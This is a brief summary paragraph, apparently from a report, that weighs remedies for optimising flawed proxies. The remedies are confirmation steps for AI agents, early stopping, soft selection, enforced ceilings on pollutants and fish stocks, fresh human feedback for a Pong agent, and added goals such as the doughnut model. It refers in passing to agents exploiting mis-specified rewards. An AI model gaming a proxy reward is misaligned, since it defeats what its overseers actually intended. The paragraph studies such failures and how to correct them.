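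Requiring confirmation has the clearest benefit for AI agents, but they complete fewer tasks. Early stopping is reliable only when someone knows how wrong the proxy could be, and it can lose almost half the reward. Soft selection has few drawbacks but has produced only small gains on robots. Enforced ceilings have worked for particular pollutants and fish stocks. New feedback corrected the Pong agent but required more human judgements. The evidence is weakest for adding goals, because changing the weights hardly helped the robot overall and there is little evidence yet that the doughnut has changed cities' results.
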